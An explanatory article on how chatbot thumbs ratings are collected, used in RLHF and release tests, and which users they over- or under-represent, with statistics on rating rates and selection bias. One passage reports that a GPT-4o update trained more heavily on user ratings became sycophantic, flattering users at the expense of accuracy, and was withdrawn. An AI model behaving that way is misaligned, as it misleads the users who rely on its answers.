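# Whose Preferences Do Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings of Chatbots Represent?

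## What does a thumbs-up record, and how does it reach a chatbot's training?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini place a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beneath their answers. A user can click one to tell the company behind the chatbot that the answer was good or bad. A thumbs rating is one such click on one answer, made during ordinary use. Some companies use these ratings to train the language models that write the answers and to judge whether a new version is ready for release.

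Rating a chatbot's answers is optional. A rating user gives at least one thumbs rating or similar reaction, and a silent user gives none, whatever they think of the answers. Training changes the chatbot for both, so it matters whether rating users want the same things as silent users.

### The button

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way of collecting feedback on those features. Among the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, thumbs were the most common format. A click often opens a short form with a list of possible reasons and a box for comments, and the user can usually skip both. In Gemini, the buttons read "Good response" and "Bad response", and adding a reason is optional, according to Google's *Send feedback or report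 a problem with Gemini Apps*.

A thumbs rating is hard to interpret without a reason. A thumbs-down on an answer about tenancy law could mean that the answer was wrong, too long, or correct but unwelcome. A thumbs-up often carries even less information, since many of the products asked for details only after a negative rating. Frik and colleagues also watched 13 eBay users try out a feedback tool, and the users disagreed on whether the thumbs referred to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Some of those who had to report something harmful skipped the thumbs and looked for a more serious channel. The sample was small and limited to eBay customers aged 36 to 70, but other people could plausibly be confused too.

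A rating is also hard to take back. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) found that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after sending it, even if they later learned something that altered their view. Re-entering the prompt does not help much, because the model will probably write a different answer. Frik and colleagues found the same limit in many of the products they inspected. In those products, someone who rates a chatbot's advice and later regrets following it cannot change the rating.

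Third, a thumbs rating doesn't record a comparison, because the user judges one answer without seeing what else the model might have written. Google, however, occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its site for developers, two answers side by side and asks which they prefer, and ChatGPT has made similar requests. These choices are a separate kind of data from thumbs ratings, and most methods for training on human judgments start from comparisons like these.

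### From judgments to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the field, traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who trained programs in 2017 to play Atari games and control robots using people's choices between two options. Ouyang and colleagues brought it to large language models in 2022. The company starts with a model that has already learned from example answers, then goes through four steps.

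1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person says which answer is better, or ranks them all.
3. The company trains a second model, the reward model, on many such judgments. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a number that predicts how people would score the answer.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

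OpenAI used this method for the first ChatGPT. It took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, sampled several alternative replies at a point in each conversation, and had trainers rank them.

Step 3 usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning comparisons into scores. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

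The probability that A is chosen is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, and this gives comparisons an advantage over thumbs. Suppose one person is easily pleased and another is hard to please. Asked to choose between A and B, both apply their own standard to both answers, and the standard drops out. With a thumbs rating it stays in. A simple way to write this is to replace r(B) with b, the bar an answer must clear for that user:

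P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − b)).

If A scores 1, a lenient user with a bar of 0 approves about 73% of the time and a strict user with a bar of 2 about 27% of the time, so the same answer produces very different data. A company could try to estimate each user's bar, but one or two clicks from a person provide almost no information about it. The bar may well also shift with the subject, if people are more forgiving about recipes than about tax.

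Comparisons cancel out differences in how strictly people rate, but not differences in what they like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, describes the feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". A single reward model trained on judgments from people who disagree still gives each answer one score.

### Annotators and users

Most comparisons come from paid annotators, whom a company hires to compare or score answers under written guidelines, usually answers to other people's prompts. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) gave annotators a prompt, two responses and a slider from 1 (the first response is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The slider has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie must still choose 4 or 5. Such guidelines do not necessarily impose the company's taste, since Lambert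 defined "helpful" as whatever the annotator personally finds more useful.

Unlike a paid annotator, who works through an assigned set of answers, a user with a thumbs button can read fifty answers and rate only the two that delighted or annoyed them. The annotator also has no stake in the answer. Someone paid to assess a stranger's question about a dispute with a landlord hasn't seen the lease and will never learn how the dispute ended. The user who asked the question has seen the lease, but would also like to be told that the landlord is wrong.

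So users have knowledge that annotators can't have, as well as different wants. Their ratings are also far cheaper to collect. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that large, high-quality sets of comparisons take a lot of money and time to collect, whereas thumbs ratings are a by-product of ordinary use. Frik and colleagues describe feedback from users as potentially more representative than feedback from trained annotators. That is plausible for the range of people and questions, since no company could hire a workforce as varied as its customers. But it holds for the ratings only if the customers who click resemble the ones who don't.

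### Two uses of the same click

A thumbs rating can enter training as part of a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. A company can combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company's signals are meant to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of signals help determine how the trained model behaves.

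OpenAI was already using feedback from ChatGPT's users in this way by the time of GPT-4. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, it combined users' reports of false answers with annotators' comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than its predecessor to invent facts. Thumbs data is most useful for catching false statements, because they are definite errors. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used the ratings more broadly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI did not explain in its account how it turned clicks into a score. One obvious way is to train a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up.

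The other use comes later, when a company is deciding whether to release a finished model. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares how they behave. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users, after its own checks of a model's abilities and safety, and looks at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Here the ratings inform the company's decision but do not alter the model.

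Random assignment partly fixes the weakness of thumbs ratings. It spreads strict and lenient users evenly over both versions, so their different standards should roughly cancel, much as they do in a comparison. But the ratings still leave out people who never click. If a new version pleases users who rate and irritates those who don't, its ratings will be better than the old version's. Patterns of use are the only measure on OpenAI's list that includes silent users without asking them for anything, though people may keep using a chatbot for reasons other than satisfaction.

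### What a click shares

A thumbs rating is of little use for training without the text it refers to, so companies collect the conversation along with the rating, even from users who have told them not to train on their conversations.

The setting that allows training is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A user can switch it off, but if they later rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around that answer, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

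Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a similar rule. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that the company used to train only on the chats of users who agreed, but in September 2025 switched to training on everyone's chats unless they opt out. Opting out doesn't cover feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that after a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity, and may train on it. Anthropic's terms are firmer, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The clause says the company "will" use material for training when a user gives feedback on it, even if the user has opted out.

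Feedback on Gemini can give Google more than the rated conversation. If a user turns off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting, Google does not train on their future chats unless they send feedback. When they do, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows Google to collect their last 24 hours of chats, including any files. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google uses it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google may keep the material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

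By contrast, OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business and education workspaces unless the customer agrees. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states the same policy, again with an exception for thumbs feedback. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the thumbs buttons for the whole organisation, which removes the exception.

People who opted out for privacy therefore have a reason not to use the thumbs if they know the rule, but many probably don't. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, any explanation of what happens to feedback usually appeared only after the user clicked, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote. It isn't clear how many people an earlier notice would deter. Most of the 13 eBay users felt no differently about giving feedback after reading a privacy notice, but they were rating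 shopping tools, and people tell chatbots more private things.

### Whose preferences could count

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, counted equally. A preference utilitarian deciding how a chatbot should behave would want to know what all those people prefer, including those who never rate a response.

Thumbs ratings come from the innermost of four groups:

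- **Everyone affected.** This takes in people who never open a chatbot, such as a tenant whose landlord used one to write an eviction letter. They cannot rate anything, because, as Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, only someone who has sent the chatbot a prompt can give feedback through its interface.
- **Users.** Anyone who puts questions to the chatbot belongs here, including people who use it through an employer or a school.
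- **Users whose data may be used.** Most business customers drop out at this point, along with people who have opted out. The border is a loose one, since a single click brings someone who has opted out back in for that conversation.
- **Rating users.** Most people outside this last group are free to join it and don't. Some are not free to: Gemini accepts ratings only from users who have signed in, and an employee whose company has switched off Claude's buttons has nothing to click.

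A signal's constituency is the set of people whose preferences it counts, together with the weight each of them receives. A company that hires annotators chooses the constituency by deciding whom to hire and how much work to give each of them. With thumbs ratings, users determine it themselves by choosing whether and how often to rate. Unless the company corrects for this, a person who rates forty answers has forty times the weight of a person who rates one, and a user who never rates has none.

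## How many answers are rated, and by whom?

Chatbot users rate very few of the answers they read. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, leave a "Love" reaction on about 0.1% of its messages. To leave one, a user presses and holds the message and then picks a heart. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who reads 20 answers a week would leave about one heart a year.

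Thumbs ratings were somewhat more common in Cider Chat, an assistant that helps Google's own programmers with code. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) randomly sampled 372 programmers who had each made more than ten requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. The programmers sent the assistant about 36,000 prompts in about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the replies (0.6%). Those ratings fell in about 120 conversations (2% of the total), so at most about 120 of the 372 programmers gave one, and at least two thirds rated nothing in the nine weeks.

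Rates were much higher for BlenderBot 3, an older research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, partly to learn from how people talked to it. In an early count of about 24,000 messages, users liked 3.4 to 4.0%, depending on the version, and disliked about 3%. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed a much larger set, about 227,000 conversations from August to November 2022. They found that users had rated between 4 and 5% of the chatbot's messages, split fairly evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

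| Source | Chatbot | Type of rating | Share of answers | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Meta AI (reported 2025) | Love reaction | about 0.1% | – | – |
| Nam and colleagues | Cider Chat (March–May 2025) | Thumbs | about 0.6% | about 2% | at most about a third |
| Xu and colleagues | BlenderBot 3 (August–November 2022) | Thumbs | 4 to 5% | 19% | 31% |

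The rows in this table measure different things, so the table is not evidence of a decline between 2022 and 2025. The heart in Meta's figure takes two steps to give and seems out of place as a response to a correct answer about tax, even when the user is pleased. Meta's figure also leaves out negative reactions, while the other two include thumbs-down.

The users also came for different reasons. Google's programmers were working, and Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. BlenderBot's visitors were trying out a research project, and the data includes only those who agreed to share their chats. They were probably more willing than most people to help the developer. Google's sample excludes about half the assistant's users, those who made ten requests or fewer.

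The rating rate also depends on what is counted. In the BlenderBot data, it is 4% for answers, 19% for conversations and 31% for people. The rate for answers shows how much data a company gets, while the rate for people is more relevant to whose preferences the data contains.

Ratings can misrepresent what users think because users choose which messages to rate. A low rate would be fine if the messages were chosen at random. Meta AI's millions of users generate so many messages that honest verdicts on a random 0.1% would give Meta an excellent picture of their views. But Han and colleagues found that Love reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call "AI bonding", and that people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Someone who only asks Meta AI to convert units will contribute very little to that data.

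### More answers, more votes

A person who reads more answers has more chances to rate them. A user who reads n answers and rates each with probability p, their rating propensity, will give n × p ratings on average. If two people both rate 0.6% of the answers they read, the rate in Google's data, the one who reads 1,000 answers a month will give about six ratings a month, and the one who reads 20 will give 0.12, or about one every eight months. The first person's preferences therefore have 50 times the weight in the ratings, even though both are equally likely to rate any answer they read.

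A hypothetical chatbot has ten users who each read 1,000 answers a month and 90 who each read 20. If all users were equally likely to rate an answer, the ten heavy users would give about 85% of the ratings. If the heavy users were twice as likely as the others to rate an answer, they would give about 92%.

The number of answers people read also affects whether they end up as silent users. Someone who reads n answers and has probability p of rating each one has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of giving at least one rating. In this example, that chance is more than 99% a month for the heavy user and 11% for the light one. So some silent users may have nothing against rating and may simply have read too few answers to have rated one.

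Ratings are probably concentrated further among users who are more willing to click. BlenderBot wrote about 12 messages per conversation. If every message had the same 4.5% chance of being rated, about 42% of conversations of that length would have contained at least one rating. Only 19% of conversations did, and they averaged nearly three ratings each. Some of the gap must come from variation in length, since a two-message conversation offers few chances to click, but some very likely comes from a minority of users who clicked repeatedly.

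The number of answers a person gets from a chatbot is a poor measure of how much those answers matter to them. Someone who asks a single question about a lump they have found may care more about the answer than a shop owner cares about any of 500 product descriptions. A preference utilitarian might still accept some extra weight for heavy users, because a chatbot's behavior matters a lot to someone who relies on it all day.

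### A survey of ChatGPT users

The share of answers that get rated doesn't show who rated them. When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT's feedback tools, there was no freely available data on the number or characteristics of users who submitted feedback, so they ran their own survey in May 2023.

They posted it on their social media accounts, on forums for people who build or follow AI, and on a ChatGPT server on the chat platform Discord. To reach people outside those circles, they also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, after a screening survey that asked about chatbot use and feedback. They ended up with 526 respondents:

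- Over three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men.
- 55% lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom, 16% in Africa and 10% in the United Kingdom. Under 5% lived in North America and under 2% in Asia.
- 41% had used tools for AI, machine learning or data science before ChatGPT, and 21% worked or had worked in those fields.
- 72% used ChatGPT at least weekly, though only 12% used it daily.

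Of these respondents, 76% said they had given a thumbs rating, and just over half of that group said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. These numbers are far higher than the rates above. People may overestimate how often they click, but the main reason is surely that recruitment targeted users who had given feedback. The 76% therefore can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users rate answers.

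Among the survey's respondents, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating. The association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.17, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one) and only just statistically significant after Cooper and Zafiroglu corrected for running 40 such tests (adjusted p = 0.045). It would be expected even if daily users were no more likely to rate any given answer, because the survey asked whether people had ever rated one, and daily users had seen more answers.

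Among the respondents' characteristics, only frequent use predicted thumbs ratings. Age, gender, region, training in AI, work in AI and earlier use of AI tools all had associations close to zero. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the feedback tools appeal more to people who are familiar with AI, but their significant evidence for this concerns written comments, which people who had used AI tools before were more likely to leave.

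That is only mildly reassuring about thumbs ratings. Most of the respondents give feedback, so the survey is poorly suited to finding differences between people who do and people who don't. Only 12 respondents were 55 or over, so the survey could also have missed even a large difference between them and the young.

The strongest association in the survey was between giving thumbs ratings and answering ChatGPT's question about whether a regenerated answer was better than the original (V = 0.32). This suggests that some people tend to give feedback when a product offers the chance. The survey also asked the 152 respondents who had left written comments why they did so. Their leading motive was to contribute to the development of AI, and social or ethical concerns about ChatGPT came last among the listed motives. People who want to help improve the technology may well want different things from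 a chatbot than people who are wary of it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not statistically represent any group, whether ChatGPT users in general or those who give feedback. The participants were also early adopters, since surveys that spring found that only around 15% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The results are best treated as hypotheses about today's users.

### Why people don't click

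The survey also asked 78 people who had given no feedback why they hadn't. The most common reason, given by 35%, was that they didn't know they could, which is striking in a sample so interested in AI. Another 27% lacked the time or interest, 22% were satisfied and saw no need, and 9% didn't know how. Only one person was dissatisfied but thought feedback would make no difference. With 78 people, the exact percentages mean little.

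Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Feedback by Design*, for which they interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Eleven had experience with complex tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for purposes such as medical help and general questions. All five were among the participants who either hadn't known they could give feedback or said the chatbot had never asked for it. If that pattern held more widely, ratings would come disproportionately from people who are already good at using chatbots, but five interviews are weak evidence for this.

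Most of the interviews concerned corrections that people type into the chat, which are also uncommon. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset called WildFeedback, in which only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained such feedback. They describe four barriers:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the task, and the user gives up or starts a new chat.
- **Verifiability.** The user can't easily check whether an answer is right.
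- **Communication.** The user senses that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness.** The user gives too little detail for the chatbot to act on, often just by repeating the request.

A thumbs-down lets users criticize an answer without having to word their feedback or give details, which may be the best argument for having the buttons. But the buttons don't help users who can't tell whether an answer is correct. Those users must either stay silent or rate something else, such as how confident or friendly the answer sounded. The buttons also don't help once a user has given up. Several interviewees said they would restart the conversation, switch to another chatbot or do the work themselves, and someone doing that has little reason to rate the answer they are abandoning.

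Product design also affects how many answers are rated and by whom. Frik and colleagues examined 32 products with feedback tools and found that some buttons appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it, and others were inside menus. Some products had a feedback tool on their website but not in their mobile version. Others asked for both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on mobile. A person who uses a chatbot only on a phone may therefore give no feedback because of the device, and people without a computer probably differ from other users in age, income and country.

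Getting users to notice the thumbs is fairly easy, but motivating them to click is harder. All 13 eBay users in the tests noticed thumbs placed below an answer, although the researchers had just asked them to look for a way to report a problem. Many products gave users no reason to click, or promised only that feedback would "help improve the model", which benefits the company. Some of the eBay users doubted that anyone would read their feedback.

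Sharma and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT that let users highlight and comment on parts of an answer and helped them turn vague complaints into clear requests. Twenty people each did one writing task with this version and one with ordinary ChatGPT, and the new version led to more frequent and better feedback. The result may not carry over to months of ordinary use, because the study sessions lasted only an hour and the tasks were about participants' own experiences, so they had to correct the chatbot to do well. Still, if an interface can change who gives feedback, a company's design choices partly determine whose preferences the ratings represent, even if the company doesn't intend this.

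### Bad-faith ratings

Anyone can rate a public chatbot, including people who want to make it worse. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 as adversarial, meaning that an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. The label is rough, since it covers people who were testing the chatbot's limits as well as people who were simply abusive.

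These users rated about 3% of the chatbot's messages, compared with about 5% in ordinary conversations. To check whether the ratings were honest, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages, with three people voting on each. The table shows the share that the crowdworkers considered good.

| Users' rating | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
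| Thumbs-up | 92% | 81% |
| None | 85% | 77% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 54% | 48% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 39% | 36% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 44% | 50% |

The messages that adversarial users liked were slightly better than the ones they left unrated, and the messages they disliked were much worse. Random clicking would not have produced these differences. Xu and colleagues infer that much of this feedback may be genuine, even from people who were being unpleasant to the chatbot. Their inference seems right, though it holds least well for the "inappropriate" label, where a bad-faith rating could do the most harm.

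More of the disagreement in the table comes from ordinary conversations than from trolling. In ordinary conversations, the crowdworkers approved of more than half the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Some of those users may have misclicked or been careless. Others may have judged the reply by what they had meant to ask, which a crowdworker could only guess.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated an extreme case in which many raters act in bad faith. They trained a model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using sets of just 200 messages labeled by simulated users. The model was wrong 4% of the time when all the labels were honest, and 31% of the time when half the simulated users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

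They then tried several ways of filtering out the trolls. The best one for this case works in three steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels in the rest, repeating this until every label has a prediction.
2. Compare each user's labels with the predictions, and discard all the labels of anyone who disagrees too often.
3. Among the remaining users, discard individual labels that contradict the prediction.

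Looking at a user's whole record cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. But no filter helped against simulated users who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. Ju and colleagues found that looking at the whole user also worked better on real BlenderBot conversations, but there they were detecting bad messages from users, not bad ratings.

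Xu and colleagues later applied a filter of this kind to the real thumbs ratings. A model trained on the ratings agreed with crowdworkers' verdicts 80.7% of the time without the filter and 82.0% with it. The improvement was small either because there were few bad-faith raters to remove or because the filter missed most of them. The first explanation is more likely, since the adversarial users' ratings looked largely genuine. But this was a research demonstration in 2022, and people have more to gain from manipulating a chatbot that millions use.

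Filtering can make the ratings less representative of all users. The filter treats disagreement with a model's predictions as evidence of bad faith, and the model learns those predictions mostly from the majority. A person with sincere but unusual tastes can therefore be mistaken for a troll, and the more consistently they rate by those tastes, the more likely the filter is to discard all their ratings.

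## Are silent users as satisfied as those who rate?

Low rating rates do little harm if users who rate are as satisfied as those who don't. There is little evidence on whether this is true of chatbot users, and studies of other services have reached different conclusions. Simple arithmetic can still show how far off the ratings could be.

### From clicking habits to a biased average

Suppose a company wants to know what share of conversations satisfied the user. Let S be 1 for a conversation that did and 0 for one that didn't, and let p be the chance that the user rates it. The share the company wants is the average of S over all conversations, written E[S]. But it only sees the rated conversations, and those with a higher p are more likely to be among them. The average it sees is therefore

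raters' mean satisfaction = E[p × S] / E[p].

The covariance of p and S measures whether the two go together:

Cov(p, S) = E[p × S] − E[p] × E[S].

It is positive if satisfied users are more likely to click, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if satisfaction makes no difference. Dividing both sides by E[p] gives the bias:

raters' mean satisfaction − everyone's mean satisfaction = Cov(p, S) / E[p].

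If people click the thumb that matches their opinion, raters' mean satisfaction equals the positivity rate, the share of thumbs ratings that are thumbs-up. The average for "everyone" still counts a heavy user once per conversation, so the formula separates the effect of who clicks from the effect of who chats most.

This table assumes 10,000 conversations, of which 7,000 satisfied the user. Satisfied users click a rating 1% of the time, and only the rate for dissatisfied users changes.

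| Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.5% | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| 3% | 70 | 90 | 44% |

The product is equally good in all three rows, so only the ratio between the two clicking rates affects the positivity rate. If satisfied and dissatisfied users both clicked ten times as often as in the second row, the positivity rate would still be 82%. Collecting more ratings would therefore make the company's estimate more precise but no less biased.

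A positivity rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how many conversations were satisfactory. A company would see a rate of 70% if 54% of conversations were satisfactory and satisfied users rated twice as often as dissatisfied ones, or if 88% were satisfactory and dissatisfied users rated three times as often as satisfied ones.

A company that only needs to know which of two versions is better can compare their positivity rates if the ratio stays the same, because the version that satisfies more people will then also have the higher rate. But the ratio can differ between kinds of conversation, and so can the effect of an update.

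### An update that pleases the people who click

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, 10,000 for companionship and 90,000 about work. Users rate 2% of the companionship conversations and 0.2% of the work conversations. These rates are invented, but it is plausible that people rate companionship conversations more often, since Meta AI's users left their Love reactions disproportionately in personal conversations.

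At first, 70% of companionship conversations and 70% of work conversations are satisfactory, and within each kind, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. Then the company releases an update that makes the chatbot warmer and wordier, which improves the companionship conversations and makes the work conversations worse.

| | Companionship | Work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
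| Conversations | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Ratings | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Satisfactory before the update | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Satisfactory after the update | 90% | 60% | 63% |
| Thumbs-up before the update | 140 | 126 | 266 (70%) |
| Thumbs-up after the update | 180 | 108 | 288 (75.8%) |

The positivity rate rises by almost six points while true satisfaction falls by seven. Companionship makes up a tenth of the conversations but more than half of the ratings, so 2,000 more satisfactory conversations there raise the positivity rate more than 9,000 fewer at work lower it.

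The example holds for a wide range of gains and losses. With these rating rates, the ratings improve whenever the gain in companionship is more than 0.9 times the loss at work, but true satisfaction falls whenever the gain is less than nine times the loss. Any update between those limits therefore improves the ratings while lowering true satisfaction.

Comparing the positivity rate with true satisfaction before the update wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the two matched exactly and the ratings would have seemed unbiased. An A/B test wouldn't have revealed it either, because companionship chats account for most of the ratings of both versions. A real test would need more than 380 ratings per version to rule out chance, and a larger test would make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

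The company could correct the ratings in this example if it knew which conversations were about companionship, because satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click within each kind of conversation. It could not do the same in the earlier example, where satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates even in otherwise identical conversations. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because whether a rating is absent depends on what it would have been, even after allowing for known differences. Finding out which situation applies to real chatbots requires data.

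### Silence on eBay and Yahoo

Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied eBay auctions of rare coins, where buyers and sellers could rate each other and almost all ratings were positive. They estimated how satisfied the silent traders were from patterns in who gave feedback and when. They found that traders were more likely to leave feedback when they were satisfied.

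Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, measured a seller's quality by dividing positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including unrated ones, so that silence lowered the score. In an experiment on eBay, buyers whose search results favoured sellers with high scores were more likely to return to the site. This is good evidence that silence on eBay partly reflected dissatisfaction.

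Copying their measure for chatbots without checking that it fits would be a mistake. An eBay buyer who complained in the years of the coin study risked a bad rating in return, and many people dislike criticising a small seller in public. Thumbs ratings are private and a chatbot can't retaliate, so unhappy users lack these two good reasons to keep quiet. Dividing thumbs-ups by all answers would also mostly measure how often people click, which depends on the subject. If a chatbot answered more tax questions and had fewer personal conversations, its score would fall even if users were just as satisfied.

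Chatbot companies could more easily copy the design of the Yahoo study. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) asked users of Yahoo's music service to rate songs picked at random, so they didn't have to guess what the missing ratings would have been. They then compared these ratings with the ones users had chosen to give. Low ratings were much more common for the random songs.

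However, the direction of the Yahoo result may not carry over to chatbots. Music listeners seek out songs they expect to like and often rate their favourites. Chatbot users choose the question but don't know what the answer will be, so they can't avoid bad answers as easily as listeners can avoid bad songs.

### Customer-service chats

The large study closest to chatbots is Park, Cha and Rhim's *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), which analysed about 167,000 text chats between customers and human support staff. The chats came from a year of Samsung's live chat service for products sold in the United States. After each chat, customers were asked to rate it from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). They rated 16.2% of the chats, giving 68% of those a 4 or 5 and about 20% a 1 or 2.

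Park and colleagues trained a neural network on the rated chats to estimate how customers who left no rating felt. The network used the words and the pauses between messages to predict whether a customer was dissatisfied, meaning a rating of 1 or 2. It was right 81% of the time on rated chats held back for testing. It predicted that 54.5% of the customers in the unrated chats were dissatisfied.

If that figure is right, about half of all the chats left the customer dissatisfied, compared with a fifth of the rated ones. About 25% of customers who were not dissatisfied would have answered the survey, but only 7% of those who were. The ratio between those response rates is nearly four to one, which is larger than the ratio that turned 70% into 82% in the first example.

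The estimate may be too high because Park and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of dissatisfied and other customers, which can make a network predict dissatisfaction too often. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 82% of dissatisfied customers and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. With those error rates, it would have flagged about 33% of silent customers if they had been as satisfied as the raters. It flagged 54.5%, so this problem alone doesn't explain the result.

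A more serious problem is that the network learned only from customers who answered the survey. Someone who gets the right answer and closes the window without saying thanks may leave a record that closely resembles an angry customer's. As a check, three people read 100 of the unrated chats, and the network's predictions agreed only loosely with their majority verdicts (kappa = 0.296, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The readers agreed better with one another (kappa = 0.508). Judging by the study, Samsung's silent customers were probably less satisfied than its raters, but the 54.5% figure is a rough guess.

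As with thumbs ratings, customers in Samsung's survey couldn't see or copy one another's scores. But the survey came only once, at the end, when some customers who had given up may already have left. An annoyed chatbot user can click thumbs-down before leaving, which could weaken or even reverse the bias towards satisfied users.

### Rated and unrated answers from assistants

For automated assistants, the evidence is more mixed. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that guided people through recipes and household projects on Amazon's Alexa devices. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users gave one in 16.7% of about 30,000 conversations. The average was 3.44, with ratings clustered at 1 and 5. Ratings averaged 3.84 among users who started a task and 3.05 among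 those who didn't.

Ferreira and colleagues take the clusters to mean that people mostly rate after strongly good or bad experiences. This is a reasonable guess, but the clusters don't prove it. The study has no scores for the unrated conversations, and silent users might also have given mostly 1s and 5s.

If the guess is right, delighted and furious users both click, their effects on the average offset each other, and the covariance in the bias formula can be close to zero. The average rating would then be about right even though clicking depended heavily on how people felt. But the formula wouldn't show that the ratings included very little from people with lukewarm opinions, and a company could easily overlook an update that improved the answers those people received from dull to decent.

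The study also shows why it is risky to use outsiders' ratings to estimate how satisfied silent users are. Three annotators read 100 of the rated conversations and scored them from the user's point of view. Ferreira and colleagues report an average of 2.7 from the annotators and 3.4 from users, and they attribute the gap to the annotators' stricter standards. But the sample had 20 conversations at each of the five rating levels, so the users' average for those conversations must be 3.0, and the gap is about 0.3 points rather than 0.7.

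The disagreement over individual conversations was larger. When scores were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61%. So if annotators score a set of unrated conversations poorly, the silent users may have been unhappy, or the annotators may be harder to please than the users. To distinguish between these explanations, the same annotators have to judge both rated and unrated conversations.

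Xu and colleagues did this for BlenderBot 3 and found the opposite pattern to Samsung's. Crowdworkers approved of roughly 70% of rated messages in ordinary conversations, against 85% of unrated ones. The 70% is the average of their approval rates for liked and disliked messages, which were about equally common. Bad messages seem to have been at least twice as likely as good ones to be rated.

This is the most direct evidence from a chatbot, but it has two limits. The crowdworkers judged whether a message was good, not whether it satisfied the person who received it. Also, the visitors were testing a research project, and pointing out its mistakes was probably part of the appeal, so people who use a chatbot for work may behave differently.

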